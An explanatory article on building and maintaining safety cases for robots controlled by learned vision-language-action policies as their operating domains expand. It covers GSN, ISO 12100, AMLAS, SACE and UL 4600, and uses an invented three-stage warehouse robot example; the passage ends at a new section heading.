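# Safety cases for robots with learned policies and expanding operating domains

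## What is a safety case, and why do learned policies strain it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards and regulations now require one.

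Robots are a newer and harder subject for a safety case. A trained model now controls the movements of some robots, whereas older machines follow a program that an engineer wrote. A robot's operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which it may act. Operators may start with a narrow domain (one task, one building, trained staff) and widen it later. A safety case holds only for the domain it describes, so it needs new argument and evidence each time the domain widens.

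### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has five parts. Claims are statements that can be true or false. The argument is the reasoning that leads from some claims to others. Evidence, such as test records, calculations and inspection reports, supports the lowest-level claims. Context specifies what the claims are about, and assumptions are statements the writer takes as true without support.

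Suppose that an arm moves boxes from a pallet to a conveyor inside a fenced cell. A very small safety case for it would have three levels:

1. Top claim: the arm is acceptably safe while it moves boxes of up to 10 kg inside its cell.
2. Supporting claims, one for each hazard: (a) the arm cannot strike a person, because opening the gate stops it before anyone can reach it; (b) a box that the arm drops cannot hit anyone outside the cell.
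3. Evidence: for (a), measurements of the stopping time and a fault analysis of the gate switch; for (b), the results of throwing boxes at the fence.

The context is the drawing of the cell and the list of boxes. One assumption is that people enter through the gate and do not climb the fence. The argument from the second level to the first is that the arm has only two hazards and the engineers have dealt with both. This is the weakest step, because if there is a third hazard that nobody thought of, the top claim may be false even if all the evidence is sound.

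Engineers usually draw such a structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the rules. A claim is called a "goal" and goes in a rectangle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains how a goal follows from the goals beneath it. A "solution", in a circle, points to an item of evidence. An assumption goes in an oval marked A. Solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context. The standard forbids loops, since a goal must not support itself, even indirectly. Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument below the point where the writer attaches them, so if the list of boxes changes, the engineers must reread everything under the top claim.

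The Safety-Critical Systems Club states that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts but does not establish that the argument is true, and it recommends that reviewers argue against the case as well as for it. The diagram helps them find specific steps to challenge. In the cell example, a reviewer can point to the step that assumes the list of hazards is complete and ask where the list came from.

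### How machinery safety traditionally works

For machines, the list comes from a risk assessment. ISO 12100, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out the general procedure. The current edition dates from 2010. A draft of the next edition (ISO, 2025) prescribes five actions in a fixed order: determine the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, evaluate whether it needs reducing, and then eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk until it is tolerable.

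Designers set the limits first because everything else depends on them. Use limits cover the intended use, the people who will be near the machine and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. Space limits cover the machine's range of movement and the room that people need around it. Time limits cover the life of the machine and of the parts that wear out. Other limits cover such things as the material the machine processes and the temperature it works in. The designers then look for hazards in every phase from transport and installation to scrapping, including when somebody clears a jam or cleans the machine.

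Risk in this scheme combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid or limit the harm once the event begins. Designers reduce the risk by three methods, in strict order of preference. They first change the design, for example by widening a gap so that it cannot crush a hand or by slowing a moving part. If that is not enough, they add safeguards such as fences, light curtains and stops. Finally, they describe any remaining risk in instructions and warnings. ISO prefers this order because a property of the machine itself is likely to stay effective, whereas even good guards can fail or be defeated, and people may ignore instructions. Many safeguards depend on a safety function, meaning a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The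 gate switch performs one when it stops the arm.

The procedure also allows a designer to compare a machine's risks with those of a similar machine only if the uses, hazards, specifications and conditions are comparable. The designer must still assess the actual conditions of use. ISO's example compares a band saw for meat with a band saw for wood. A designer also may not infer low risk from the absence of accidents.

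All this suits a machine that runs a fixed program. A welding arm's program is a finite list of positions and speeds, and the arm repeats the same motions until somebody edits it. An engineer can replay the program, mark out the space the arm sweeps through, find where it moves fastest with the heaviest load, and calculate how far it travels after a stop command. The fence goes outside that worst case.

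Machine learning complicates the first of the five actions. A technical report by ISO (2021) considers how far the old procedure still applies, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) reproduces it in full. The report's main example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a factory, first on fixed routes and then with an AI application that picks the route and speed.

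| | Vehicle on fixed routes | Vehicle with AI routing |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Known routes | Routes and speeds vary with distances and obstacles |
| Space | Known movement, known contact with people | Movement varies inside a set boundary; contact with people inside it is undetermined |
| Speed | Known | Varies within set limits |
| New collision risks | None | Higher speed, harder acceleration, sudden turns, too little clearance |
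| Main protection | Guards | Sensors that slow, stop or redirect the vehicle; a speed low enough that contact does no harm |

The report concludes that ISO 12100 can deal completely with the risks that AI brings to a machine, provided that the manufacturer specifies the boundaries within which the AI acts. In a second supporting example, a laser cutter learns better ways to push finished parts out of a metal sheet, and the manufacturer copies what one machine has learned to all the others of its type. The learning adds no hazard, because guards keep people away from the cutting table whatever the pins and suction cups do. But the conclusion depends heavily on the specified boundaries. The report's scope excludes machine learning designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, as well as AI inside the safety functions themselves.

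Some in the industry think the procedure is already out of date. Sharif (2026) objects in *Rethinking robotic safety* that existing practice often assumes pre-programmed paths whose worst case designers can bound and document, an assumption that fails for robots running foundation models. Sharif is a founder of 3Laws, a robot safety company, and so has a commercial interest. The objection is also too broad, because a motor's top speed, an arm's reach and the weight it can lift are hardware properties that bound the worst case for speed and force under any program. Designers do lose the list of movements the robot will make within those bounds. That hardly matters for the factory vehicle, since the main danger is a collision and a slow vehicle that detects people is tolerable on any route. It matters more for a robot that handles knives, hot pans or medicines, where much of the danger depends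 on which object the robot takes and what it does with it.

### How a learned policy turns an instruction into movement

In robotics, a policy is the rule that determines what a robot does next based on what it senses. In a learned policy, that rule is a trained model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an especially general learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the red block and place it in the bowl", and outputs robot actions.

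*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder divides each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A large language model receives these numbers, the instruction and, in many systems, the positions of the robot's joints. An action decoder converts the result into commands for the joints or the gripper. Some decoders divide each movement into a fixed set of small steps and pick them one at a time, much as a language model picks words. Others output continuous values, often by transforming random noise into a movement. Decoders that start from noise can produce different movements from the same image and instruction. Many VLAs also produce actions in chunks, so the robot carries out a short sequence of movements based on a single observation.

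Formally the policy is a conditional probability:

p(next action | images and joint readings so far, instruction)

Most VLAs learn it by imitation. Developers begin with a vision and language model trained on material from the internet, and then train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task properly, often under a person's remote control. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. Training adjusts the model's parameters, of which there may be several billion, so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

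−Σ log p(demonstrated action | what the robot had sensed, instruction)

The sum is over the steps of each demonstration, and training minimises its average over all the demonstrations. It is small when the model gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did, and it contains no term for harm. A model trained this way is careful to the extent that the demonstrators were, in situations that resemble theirs.

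### What the safety case loses

First, a safety case for a learned policy can no longer list every movement the robot might make, because there are too many possible inputs to go through. A single high-definition video frame consists of more than 6 million values, as Paterson and colleagues point out, and a VLA responds to a history of frames combined with any sentence a user types.

Reading the code does not help much either. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the line that governs braking and check it against the specification. The code of a VLA describes how to multiply large arrays of numbers, and those numbers determine how the robot will behave near a child. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), current tools also cannot feasibly verify, by mathematical proof, a policy that runs from camera to motor through a foundation model. That leaves testing,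 whose value depends on whether the robot will behave the same way when conditions differ slightly from those of the test.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) takes a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks and varies seven things: the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of the objects. Changes to the camera and starting pose did the most damage. According to the summary of these results in *AnyCamVLA* (2026), camera changes reduced success from over 90% to below 30%. Lighting and background mattered much less, though an engineer choosing test conditions by common sense might well have started with lighting. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran the same tests on a later model, whose success rate dropped by only 1.6 percentage points when the lighting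 changed but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

The effect of wording is less clear. Rephrased instructions lowered the models' scores in *LIBERO-Plus* by about 25 points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven, which surprised the researchers. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), replacing "pick" with "grab" or "lift" lowered success for both of the models compared.

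The effect also occurs on real robots. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot whose policy had trained on several camera views hung headphones on a stand in only 5 of 30 attempts when the camera was in a new position. A training method designed to fix the problem raised that to 14 of 30. With the same method and a new camera position, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid. Sensitivity to camera position therefore varies by task, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about how the robot will do on another.

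These success rates matter to a safety case even though they do not measure danger, since a robot that fails to hang up a pair of headphones has usually hurt nobody. A safety case consists largely of inferences from evidence to claims, and these results show that a test with the camera in one place is poor evidence about the same robot with the camera moved.

Retraining also makes earlier safety evidence harder to reuse. When a programmer edits one routine in a conventional program, the others stay the same, so a reviewer can focus on that routine and whatever calls it. A VLA uses the same parameters for every task, so training that improves how it folds towels also changes parameters that affect how it handles glasses. The change may be harmless, but nobody can tell which behaviors it has affected by inspecting the parameters. Evidence about the old version is therefore evidence about a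 different policy, and reusing it for the new version requires a separate argument.

ISO's draft does partly address these problems. It adds an AI system's training data to the use limits that a designer should consider, and it lists unintended self-evolving behaviour of AI among the causes of malfunction. The second entry fits a machine that keeps learning during operation better than it fits a VLA, which can act on an unfamiliar scene exactly as its training has shaped it to, without any part breaking or its behaviour evolving. The text is not final. A third draft, which keeps the entry on self-evolving behaviour, went to a twelve-week ballot on July 20, 2026, according to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026).

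### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York developed two methods for building safety cases for autonomous systems. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single machine-learning component, while SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole machine in its surroundings.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides this into two claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it. To support the first, engineers describe the context and then search for hazardous scenarios, each of which combines a situation, a state of the environment and a decision by the machine. For example,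 an office robot might keep its speed as it and a person approach the same blind corner. The engineers then write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the machine must behave to avoid harm in those scenarios. They break it down into requirements for the whole design and then for its subsystems, checking at each level for new failures that the design itself may have introduced. Verification then provides evidence that the requirements are met.

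Hawkins and colleagues take a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, and they cover the work done before the machine enters service, not the management of its safety afterwards. They stop their breakdown at the subsystems and leave requirements for individual components to other guidance, which is AMLAS for components that use machine learning.

Paterson and colleagues explain AMLAS with a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. Developers first define what the component does, the system and environment it works in, and the safety requirements it must meet. To set those requirements, they ask how many missed signs would be acceptable in 1,000 miles of driving, how many signs a car meets in that distance, and how many video frames of each sign the camera captures. The answers lead to three requirements. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames,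 false detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Next the developers translate these requirements into terms that suit a trained model. Here the detector must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure that combines how many signs it finds, how many of its detections are right and how accurately it places them. It must maintain that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage to the sign and obstruction. The remaining steps cover the training data (which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced), the training itself, verification on unseen examples, and the detector's behaviour once installed in the car. The process produces a safety case for the detector, which supports one claim in the car's safety case.

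Translating safety requirements into a single score is delicate because the score can hide the failures that matter. Paterson and colleagues therefore require developers to justify the threshold by showing that the three safety requirements are satisfied. For the third requirement, developers calculate distances from the video images and show that a detection placed too inaccurately to meet the threshold also breaks the 1.2-metre limit.

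It is hard to see how the translation would work for a VLA. Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS chiefly for conventional models such as image classifiers, and they set generative models aside. For a stop-sign detector, a person can write down the right answer for every frame in advance. A robot told to clear a table has many acceptable movements and many dangerous ones, and which are which depends on what else is on the table. SACE has a related problem because it divides the safety requirements among a system's parts. A VLA sees, plans and moves with a single model, so almost every requirement falls on the one component for which nobody can write a pass criterion.

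One option is to assign the requirements to something other than the model, such as a circuit that limits speed or stops the arm. Another is to divide the model again. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* proposes a policy in which a large module reads the images and the instruction and passes a short summary to a separate module. The second module also receives plain measurements, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the final action. The safety-critical choice then depends on a module that verification tools can handle. The design relies on the observation that many safety constraints, such as not moving forward into an obstacle, concern only the robot's immediate physical relation to its surroundings. Other constraints depend on different information, such as whether the bottle in the gripper contains water or bleach.

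## How is a safety case built in stages?

A developer can put off many of these questions by starting the robot where they do not arise. For example, the safety case for a cell that contains no bleach does not need an argument about bleach. The developer writes a safety case for that cell, runs the robot there, and takes on harder conditions later with a new version of the case. A stage is one operating domain and the version of the safety case that covers it. An expansion is any change that lets the robot act in conditions the current case does not cover, and every expansion begins a new stage.

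### The framework and the case for one stage

People who work on self-driving vehicles often use "safety case" for two different things, according to Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells advice on such cases. A safety case framework sets out all the claims that the finished product will need and the types of evidence that would support them. A stage-specific safety case fills in as much of the framework as the current stage requires. Writing the framework is laborious because developers have to think the product through to its final form. But the framework helps at each expansion, because each case is visibly linked to the one before and reviewers can concentrate on the differences. Without those links, Exponent warns, reviewers may have to re-evaluate much more of the case.

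*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) publishes the top nine levels of a framework for self-driving vehicles. The framework's top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in the chosen operational design domain, the vehicle industry's term for an operating domain. The claims beneath it are that the organisation manages safety well, that engineers designed and tested the vehicle rigorously against known hazards, and that they deal properly with hazards found in operation. A developer adapts this template to its own technology, uses and limits on risk. An early case can contain little evidence about hazards found in operation, because the vehicle has not yet operated for long.

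A blank in a stage-specific case needs an explanation, since it can mean either that the claim does not apply yet or that nobody has worked on it. For example, a claim about broken glass does not apply in a cell without glass, but the case then assumes that no glass enters the cell. Somebody has to record that assumption and what keeps the glass out. Otherwise, when a glass jar arrives, nothing in the case will show that the claim now applies. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), British guidance for people who review trials of self-driving vehicles, similarly notes that parts of the guidance that do not apply at the start of a trial may apply later, for instance when the trial moves from a proving ground to public roads.

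### A warehouse robot in three stages

In an invented example, a VLA controls a one-armed wheeled robot that takes goods from shelves and packs them into boxes. The robot's developer plans three stages.

| | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Fenced cell | Open warehouse floor | Open warehouse floor |
| People nearby | None | Trained staff | Trained staff |
| Objects | 40 known types, none of glass | The same 40 types | Also unfamiliar objects, some of glass |
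| Instructions | Fixed commands from the warehouse software | The same commands | Free spoken instructions from staff |
| Policy | Version 1 | Version 1 | Version 2, after more training |
| Who watches | A technician beside the cell | Staff who have other work to do | Staff who have other work to do |
| Who restarts it after a stop | The technician | The shift supervisor, on the spot | A remote operator, through the robot's cameras |

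The last two rows belong to the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use and supervise the machine. Exponent distinguishes it from the operating domain, which for a self-driving vehicle covers conditions such as roads, weather and lighting. The concept of operations covers how a trip begins, what remote helpers do and how the service will grow. Such documents are routine in oil and gas, defence and the life sciences, but less common in the car industry.

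A change in the concept of operations can undermine evidence even if the place and the objects stay the same. Zenzic uses "safety driver" only for a person who sits in the vehicle, sees what an ordinary driver sees and has ordinary controls. Its broader term "safety operator" also covers a person who watches remotely or has only an emergency stop button. Evidence that a safety driver catches the vehicle's mistakes is weak evidence that a remote operator will. The warehouse robot has the same problem in stage B, where any member of staff can press its stop button but nobody is assigned to watch it.

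HSE, the British regulator of offshore oil and gas installations, took a similarly broad view of change. *Material change to a safety case* (2011) defines a material change as one likely to alter the basis on which HSE accepted the case. Its examples include new equipment and new activities, but also a new owner and a major change of contractor, even though neither of these physically alters the installation.

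### From stage A to stage B

An expansion takes eight steps:

1. State the new domain and the new concept of operations.
2. Compare them line by line with the old ones.
3. Find every claim whose context or assumptions have changed, and search for new hazards.
4. Mark the evidence for each claim as valid, in need of a check, or void.
5. Gather the missing evidence.
6. Have someone independent review the whole case.
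7. Release the robot into the new stage.
8. Keep a way back to the old stage.

In the warehouse, the comparison shows that the place, the people and the supervision will change. The engineers then need to know which claims depend on those rows of the table. *ODD Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, treats understanding these dependencies as a precondition for managing changes to the domain.

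Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* shows how to trace a change through a GSN diagram. If the change casts doubt on a piece of evidence, engineers follow the arrows upwards, because every claim that relies on that evidence is now in doubt. If the change affects an item of context, they reread everything below it. "Nobody is in the cell while the robot moves" is context for the warehouse robot's top claim, so taking down the fence puts the entire case in doubt. Kelly and McDermid accept that their rules are pessimistic. The rules find everything the change might affect, and engineers then decide what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for every "no impact" decision, since a mistaken one can hide the real consequences.

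The method cannot trace an assumption that nobody recorded. For example, the stage A robot might reverse without looking because nothing could be behind it in that stage. The method also cannot find a hazard that no claim in the old case covers, such as a person trapped between the robot and a shelf. The engineers therefore have to repeat the search for hazards in the new domain as though the robot were new.

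To mark the evidence, developers can borrow from a change-impact algorithm formalised in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik, 2021). The algorithm labels each element of a safety case "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". Its inputs are models of the system before and after the change, the safety case, and a table of links between the system and the safety case. An element linked to a deleted part of the system needs revision because it refers to something that no longer exists. An element linked to a changed part, or to a part that the change affects, needs rechecking. The algorithm then follows the dependencies through the safety case and marks further elements for rechecking until it finds no more.

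The marks show how much work remains. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) studied a factory vehicle that brakes when a trained vision model detects an obstacle, and they graded repairs to the safety case by difficulty. If all the evidence still holds, engineers need only update the figures recorded in the case. If some of it fails, they may be able to restore it, for example by collecting more data. The hardest repairs arise when the old argument no longer fits and people have to write a new one. The warehouse robot needs this kind of repair because its stage A argument relied on the fence to keep people away from the robot, while stage B needs an argument that the robot does not injure the people it meets.

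A repair can cause new damage, so Kelly and McDermid have engineers trace its effects as they would trace those of the original change. Suppose the engineers make the robot slow down near people. Policy version 1 learned to grasp objects at full speed and may fumble them at half speed, so the engineers also need to repeat the grasping tests.

A safety case can also withstand some changes if its writers planned for them. Kelly and McDermid recommend safety margins. Suppose the stage A case claims that the robot stops within 0.8 metres, and the longest stop in tests was 0.6 metres. If the worst floor outside the cell lengthens this to 0.7 metres, the claim still holds, and the claims that rest on it don't need to change. They also recommend supporting important claims with more than one kind of evidence. In their example, a reactor's trip system has to respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of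 the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest measured response was 2.4 seconds. When a flaw was found in the analysis tool, the measurements still supported the claim, though less strongly, while engineers redid the analysis.

The reviewer in step 6 can work for the company. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires an independent assessor but not an external one, according to the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to UL 4600. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team assess its technical substance. This division is risky when the operating domain expands, because the team wants to release the robot and may wrongly decide that some old evidence still holds. An audit can miss that mistake if the decision is traceable.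 An independent reviewer would do better to start with the evidence marked "valid" and try to show that it no longer holds.

Releasing a change has hazards of its own. Workers might need two days to take down the fence, and while it is only partly removed, neither the stage A case nor the stage B case describes the robot's surroundings. Under guidance from the CAA, the British aviation regulator, reviewers assess each transitional stage of a change individually. For the warehouse, the simplest answer is to switch the robot off until the work is finished. After that, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests a phased release, starting with a few machines in a limited role, because the full effect of a change to a machine-learning component can be hard to determine in advance. A phased release limits the harm from a mistake but does not excuse a weak case. Wagner and Carlan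 warn developers against setting low initial targets in the expectation that later updates will fix the faults.

Planning for a return to an earlier stage is easy to neglect. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs changes to railways, lists the inability to undo a change among the criteria for judging it significant. To return to stage A, the warehouse needs the old software, the fence panels and a technician who can sit beside the cell. If the technician has left the company, the stage A case no longer holds. Going back from stage C would be even harder because glass would already be on the shelves and staff would be used to talking to the robot.

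### Why old evidence should lapse by default

Carried-over evidence is evidence that engineers gathered in an earlier stage and rely on again in a later one. Some of it is still valid, so repeating every test would be wasteful. But an operator needs a rule for evidence that nobody has reassessed for the later stage.

The algorithm that Shahin and colleagues formalised has such a rule. It labels every element "reuse" unless it has marked that element to be revised or rechecked. They used the proof assistant Lean to show that their extended version, which handles a whole family of products at once, gives the same answers as the original does for each product. The proof rules out certain mistakes in the software, but engineers can still leave a link out of the table. If nobody linked the cell's fence to the test of dropped objects, the algorithm will label that test "reuse" even after the fence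 is removed.

Under the opposite rule, evidence lapses unless someone argues that it carries over. Engineers will still overlook things, but an overlooked test record now costs them an unnecessary test, whereas under the algorithm's rule it could cost somebody an injury. An argument for carrying a result over needs two premises:

1. The result depends only on certain listed factors.
2. In the new stage, each factor stays within the range that the tests covered.

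The stopping distance depends on the robot's speed and load, its brakes and the floor. An engineer can defend the first premise with elementary physics and the second with simple measurements. For a learned policy, however, nobody can list the factors that affect what it does, as the results on camera position in *LIBERO-Plus* suggest. The warehouse robot's policy has the same parameters in stage B as in stage A, but people now appear in its camera images, and no one can deduce how that affects what the robot does. The best the engineers can do is repeat a sample of the old tests in the new conditions and compare the results, which is what "in need of a check" means for a policy. The number of trials needed is a statistical question.

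Cheng and colleagues show how software can help with the second premise. Their factory vehicle sometimes brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. The safety case treats such false alarms as harmless, on the assumption that whatever is following keeps a safe distance. They turn this into a formula, which in simplified form reads:

if d(t) ≥ b and the vehicle brakes for a false alarm at time t, then d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T

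Here d is the distance to the follower, b is the longest distance the follower needs to stop, and T is the longest time the vehicle needs to stop. The engineers attach tags such as "rear agent" and "braking distance" to the formula and store it in a database with the rest of the case. If the vehicle moves to a factory where faster trucks drive behind it, they can find the assumption by searching for "rear agent" and use software to test the formula with the new figures. Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype that marks failed evidence in red on the GSN diagram. A search cannot find an assumption that nobody wrote down. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some of the tests even when all the listed evidence appears to hold, in case the argument has gaps.

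The strict rule could make operators less safe. If each new version of a policy voids most of the evidence about the old one, a developer may put off retraining that would correct a dangerous behavior. But the developer can also return to an earlier stage or ban the task in question, and neither requires a new policy. Many of the required arguments are also short. For the stopping distance, it is enough to state that the brakes, speed, load and floor are unchanged, provided that someone has checked.

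Somebody has to check the old stage, because it may have changed without any decision to change it. According to *Maintenance of the Safety Case*, the argument in an unused safety case stays valid for perhaps a year before new staff, new procedures and new uses leave it out of date. Kelly and McDermid give the example of an alarm in a train driver's cab that sounds so often that drivers learn to cancel it without thinking, while the case still assumes that they respond. The engineers who plan stage B should therefore compare it with how the cell operates today, which may differ from what the stage A case describes.

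### Which evidence survives

The table shows the procedure applied to both of the warehouse robot's expansions. The stage C column gives an assessment of the evidence the developer has at the end of stage B.

| Claim | Evidence in stage A | On entering stage B | On entering stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot does not injure anyone by striking them | Tests of the fence and gate switch | Void. New tests of person detection, speed limits and force of contact | Check: a glass object in the gripper can cut at a speed that was harmless before |
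| 2. The robot stops within 0.8 m | Measured stops with the heaviest load | Check: repeat on the worst floor outside the cell | Valid, if the load limit is the same |
| 3. The robot stays in its permitted area | Inspection of the fence | Void. New tests of a separate controller that stops the robot at a set boundary | Valid: same controller, same boundary |
| 4. The gripper keeps its hold if the power fails | Power cuts while holding each of the 40 types | Valid: same gripper, same objects | Valid for the 40 types, void for the others |
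| 5. A dropped object injures nobody | Objects thrown at the fence | Void. New drop tests and a limit on carrying height | Void for glass, which can shatter |
| 6. The robot takes the right object to the right place | Trials of policy version 1 | Check: people in view, slower movement | Void: new policy, new objects, new instructions |
| 7. Nobody restarts the robot while a person is in danger | The technician can see the whole cell | Void. New drills with shift supervisors | Void: the remote operator sees only what the cameras show |
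| 8. No instruction leads to a dangerous act | Review of every command on the list | Check: reread each command with people in mind | Void: there is no longer a list |

Claims 2 and 3 are the only ones whose evidence all still applies at the start of stage C, and neither depends on the policy. The brakes and the boundary controller work the same way whatever the VLA outputs. This gives the developer a practical reason to base as much of the case as possible on such parts, since it will then have less to redo at each expansion.

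This strategy stops working at Stage C because the review behind claim 8 went through a finite list of commands, and free-form speech has no such list. More of the same evidence will not fill the gap, so the developer needs a different argument. It might try to show that the robot stays within certain limits whatever anyone says to it, but a speed limit, for example, would not stop the robot from handing somebody the wrong bottle.

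The developer will also want to count its experience in stage B as evidence. Six months among trained staff without an injury is useful evidence about person detection and the boundary controller. It is no evidence about glass, because stage B had no glass, and little evidence about policy version 2, because the robot was not running it.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is the standard that deals most directly with safety cases for autonomous machines. Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit standards body, issued it in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which are points to consider when writing a case. Each prompt is mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The standard does not prescribe a design. ANSI, the American standards institute,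 reproduces a caution from the standard's scope that the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, and that the lists of prompts are not exhaustive.

UL 4600 was written with road vehicles in mind, but UL's *Intent and key principles* anticipates later standards that adapt it to specialised applications. Makers of warehouse robots can use UL 4600's prompts as a checklist until there is a standard for their robots.

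Wagner and Carlan report that UL 4600 stresses analysing how each change affects the safety case. They themselves advise developers to update, review and publish the case after every change relevant to safety. Their employer, Edge Case Research, helps companies apply the standard and has an interest in such work, but the advice is sound because an outdated case gives its readers false reassurance.

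UL 4600 also covers unplanned changes. It requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to reveal when a claim in the case may be false. According to Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in slides for Edge Case Research, indicators should show whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the case are true, and whether data from the field look as expected. In stage B of the warehouse, one indicator could be the number of untrained visitors who walk onto the floor each week. If that number is above zero, the robot is operating outside its stage even though the developer has changed nothing.

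Some researchers want to automate more of this process. Wagner and Carlan describe "live" safety cases, in which each claim links to the latest version of its evidence and software detects which claims a change affects. The supporting theory is incomplete. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) found no published template for arguing that safety performance indicators keep a case valid. Live links also complicate approval in stages, because a reviewer approves a particular argument based on particular results. If the links then lead to newer results, the operator is relying on a case that nobody has approved. The developer can avoid this by freezing the approved version and comparing the live one against it.

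### The objection from small steps

Staging can let risk build up without anyone approving the total. At each expansion, the reviewer compares the new stage with the last one, finds that little has changed and approves it. Suppose a company approves any expansion that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. After ten expansions, the risk can be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start, even though nobody broke the rule. This can happen without anyone intending it, because small changes are easier to get approved and engineers learn to propose them.

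European railway law meets part of the objection with a criterion called additionality. When a company decides whether a change is significant under the European Commission's regulation, it has to count the change together with earlier safety-related changes to the same part of the system that it had judged not significant. If together they amount to a significant change, the full risk assessment applies. This stops a company from avoiding an assessment by splitting one large change into smaller ones, but it doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. The regulation lets the company judge whether the risk is acceptable in several ways, including by comparing the system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use. If stage A is the reference for stage B, and stage B for stage C, small increases in risk can still add up.

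The better reply is to reassess the whole case at every expansion against a limit that does not move. In symbols, the developer fixes a limit L before stage A and requires at each stage that

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ L

where each r is the estimated risk from one hazard. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that UL 4600 judges acceptability by the overall risk of the product and highly recommends adding up the risks. Car makers, they observe, tend to treat each hazard separately and call the vehicle safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk.

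Some invented figures for the warehouse robot show why the sum matters. Let L be 1 serious injury per million hours of operation.

| Source of risk | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking a person | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dropped or broken objects | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Restarting at the wrong moment | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong object or dangerous instruction | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
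| Total | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Each expansion adds 0.5 to the risk, so a reviewer who looked only at the increase would have no more reason to refuse stage C than stage B. No single source of risk in stage C exceeds 0.3, so a reviewer who assessed the hazards one at a time might approve them all. But the total is over the limit, so the developer has to leave out the glass, restrict the instructions or lower the risk another way.

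All this depends on the limit staying fixed. Kelly and McDermid include weakening a requirement among the ways to repair a damaged case. That is reasonable when a lower-level requirement was stricter than necessary, but weakening the limit itself would again allow the small steps it was meant to prevent. UL 4600 does not prevent this on its own because, as Koopman and Widen point out, it lets the people who write a safety case define what "safe" means. Someone other than the team that wants the expansion should therefore control the limit, and any proposal to raise it should be decided separately and justified on its own.

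The sum is also only as accurate as the figures in it. Engineers can measure the force of a collision and count failures of the person detector. They have far less evidence for estimating how often a free-form spoken instruction will lead to harm, and the stage C figure of 0.3 for a wrong object or dangerous instruction could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. For hazards of this sort, a fixed limit restrains a developer less than it appears to.

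A limit per hour of operation also doesn't account for the number of robots. If a company goes from ten robots to a thousand and the injury rate stays the same, it can expect a hundred times as many injuries. Some hazards arise only when there are many robots. Koopman and Widen describe mass strandings of robotaxis, one of them attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network. A street full of stopped taxis can delay a fire engine. The concept of operations should therefore include the number of robots, and adding more than the safety case assumes is an expansion even if every robot keeps doing what it did before.

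## What is the operating domain of a general-purpose robot?

The table for the warehouse robot describes its domain by place, people, objects and instructions. A real domain needs a more detailed description, and the makers of self-driving vehicles have had the most practice at writing one.

### Domains for vehicles

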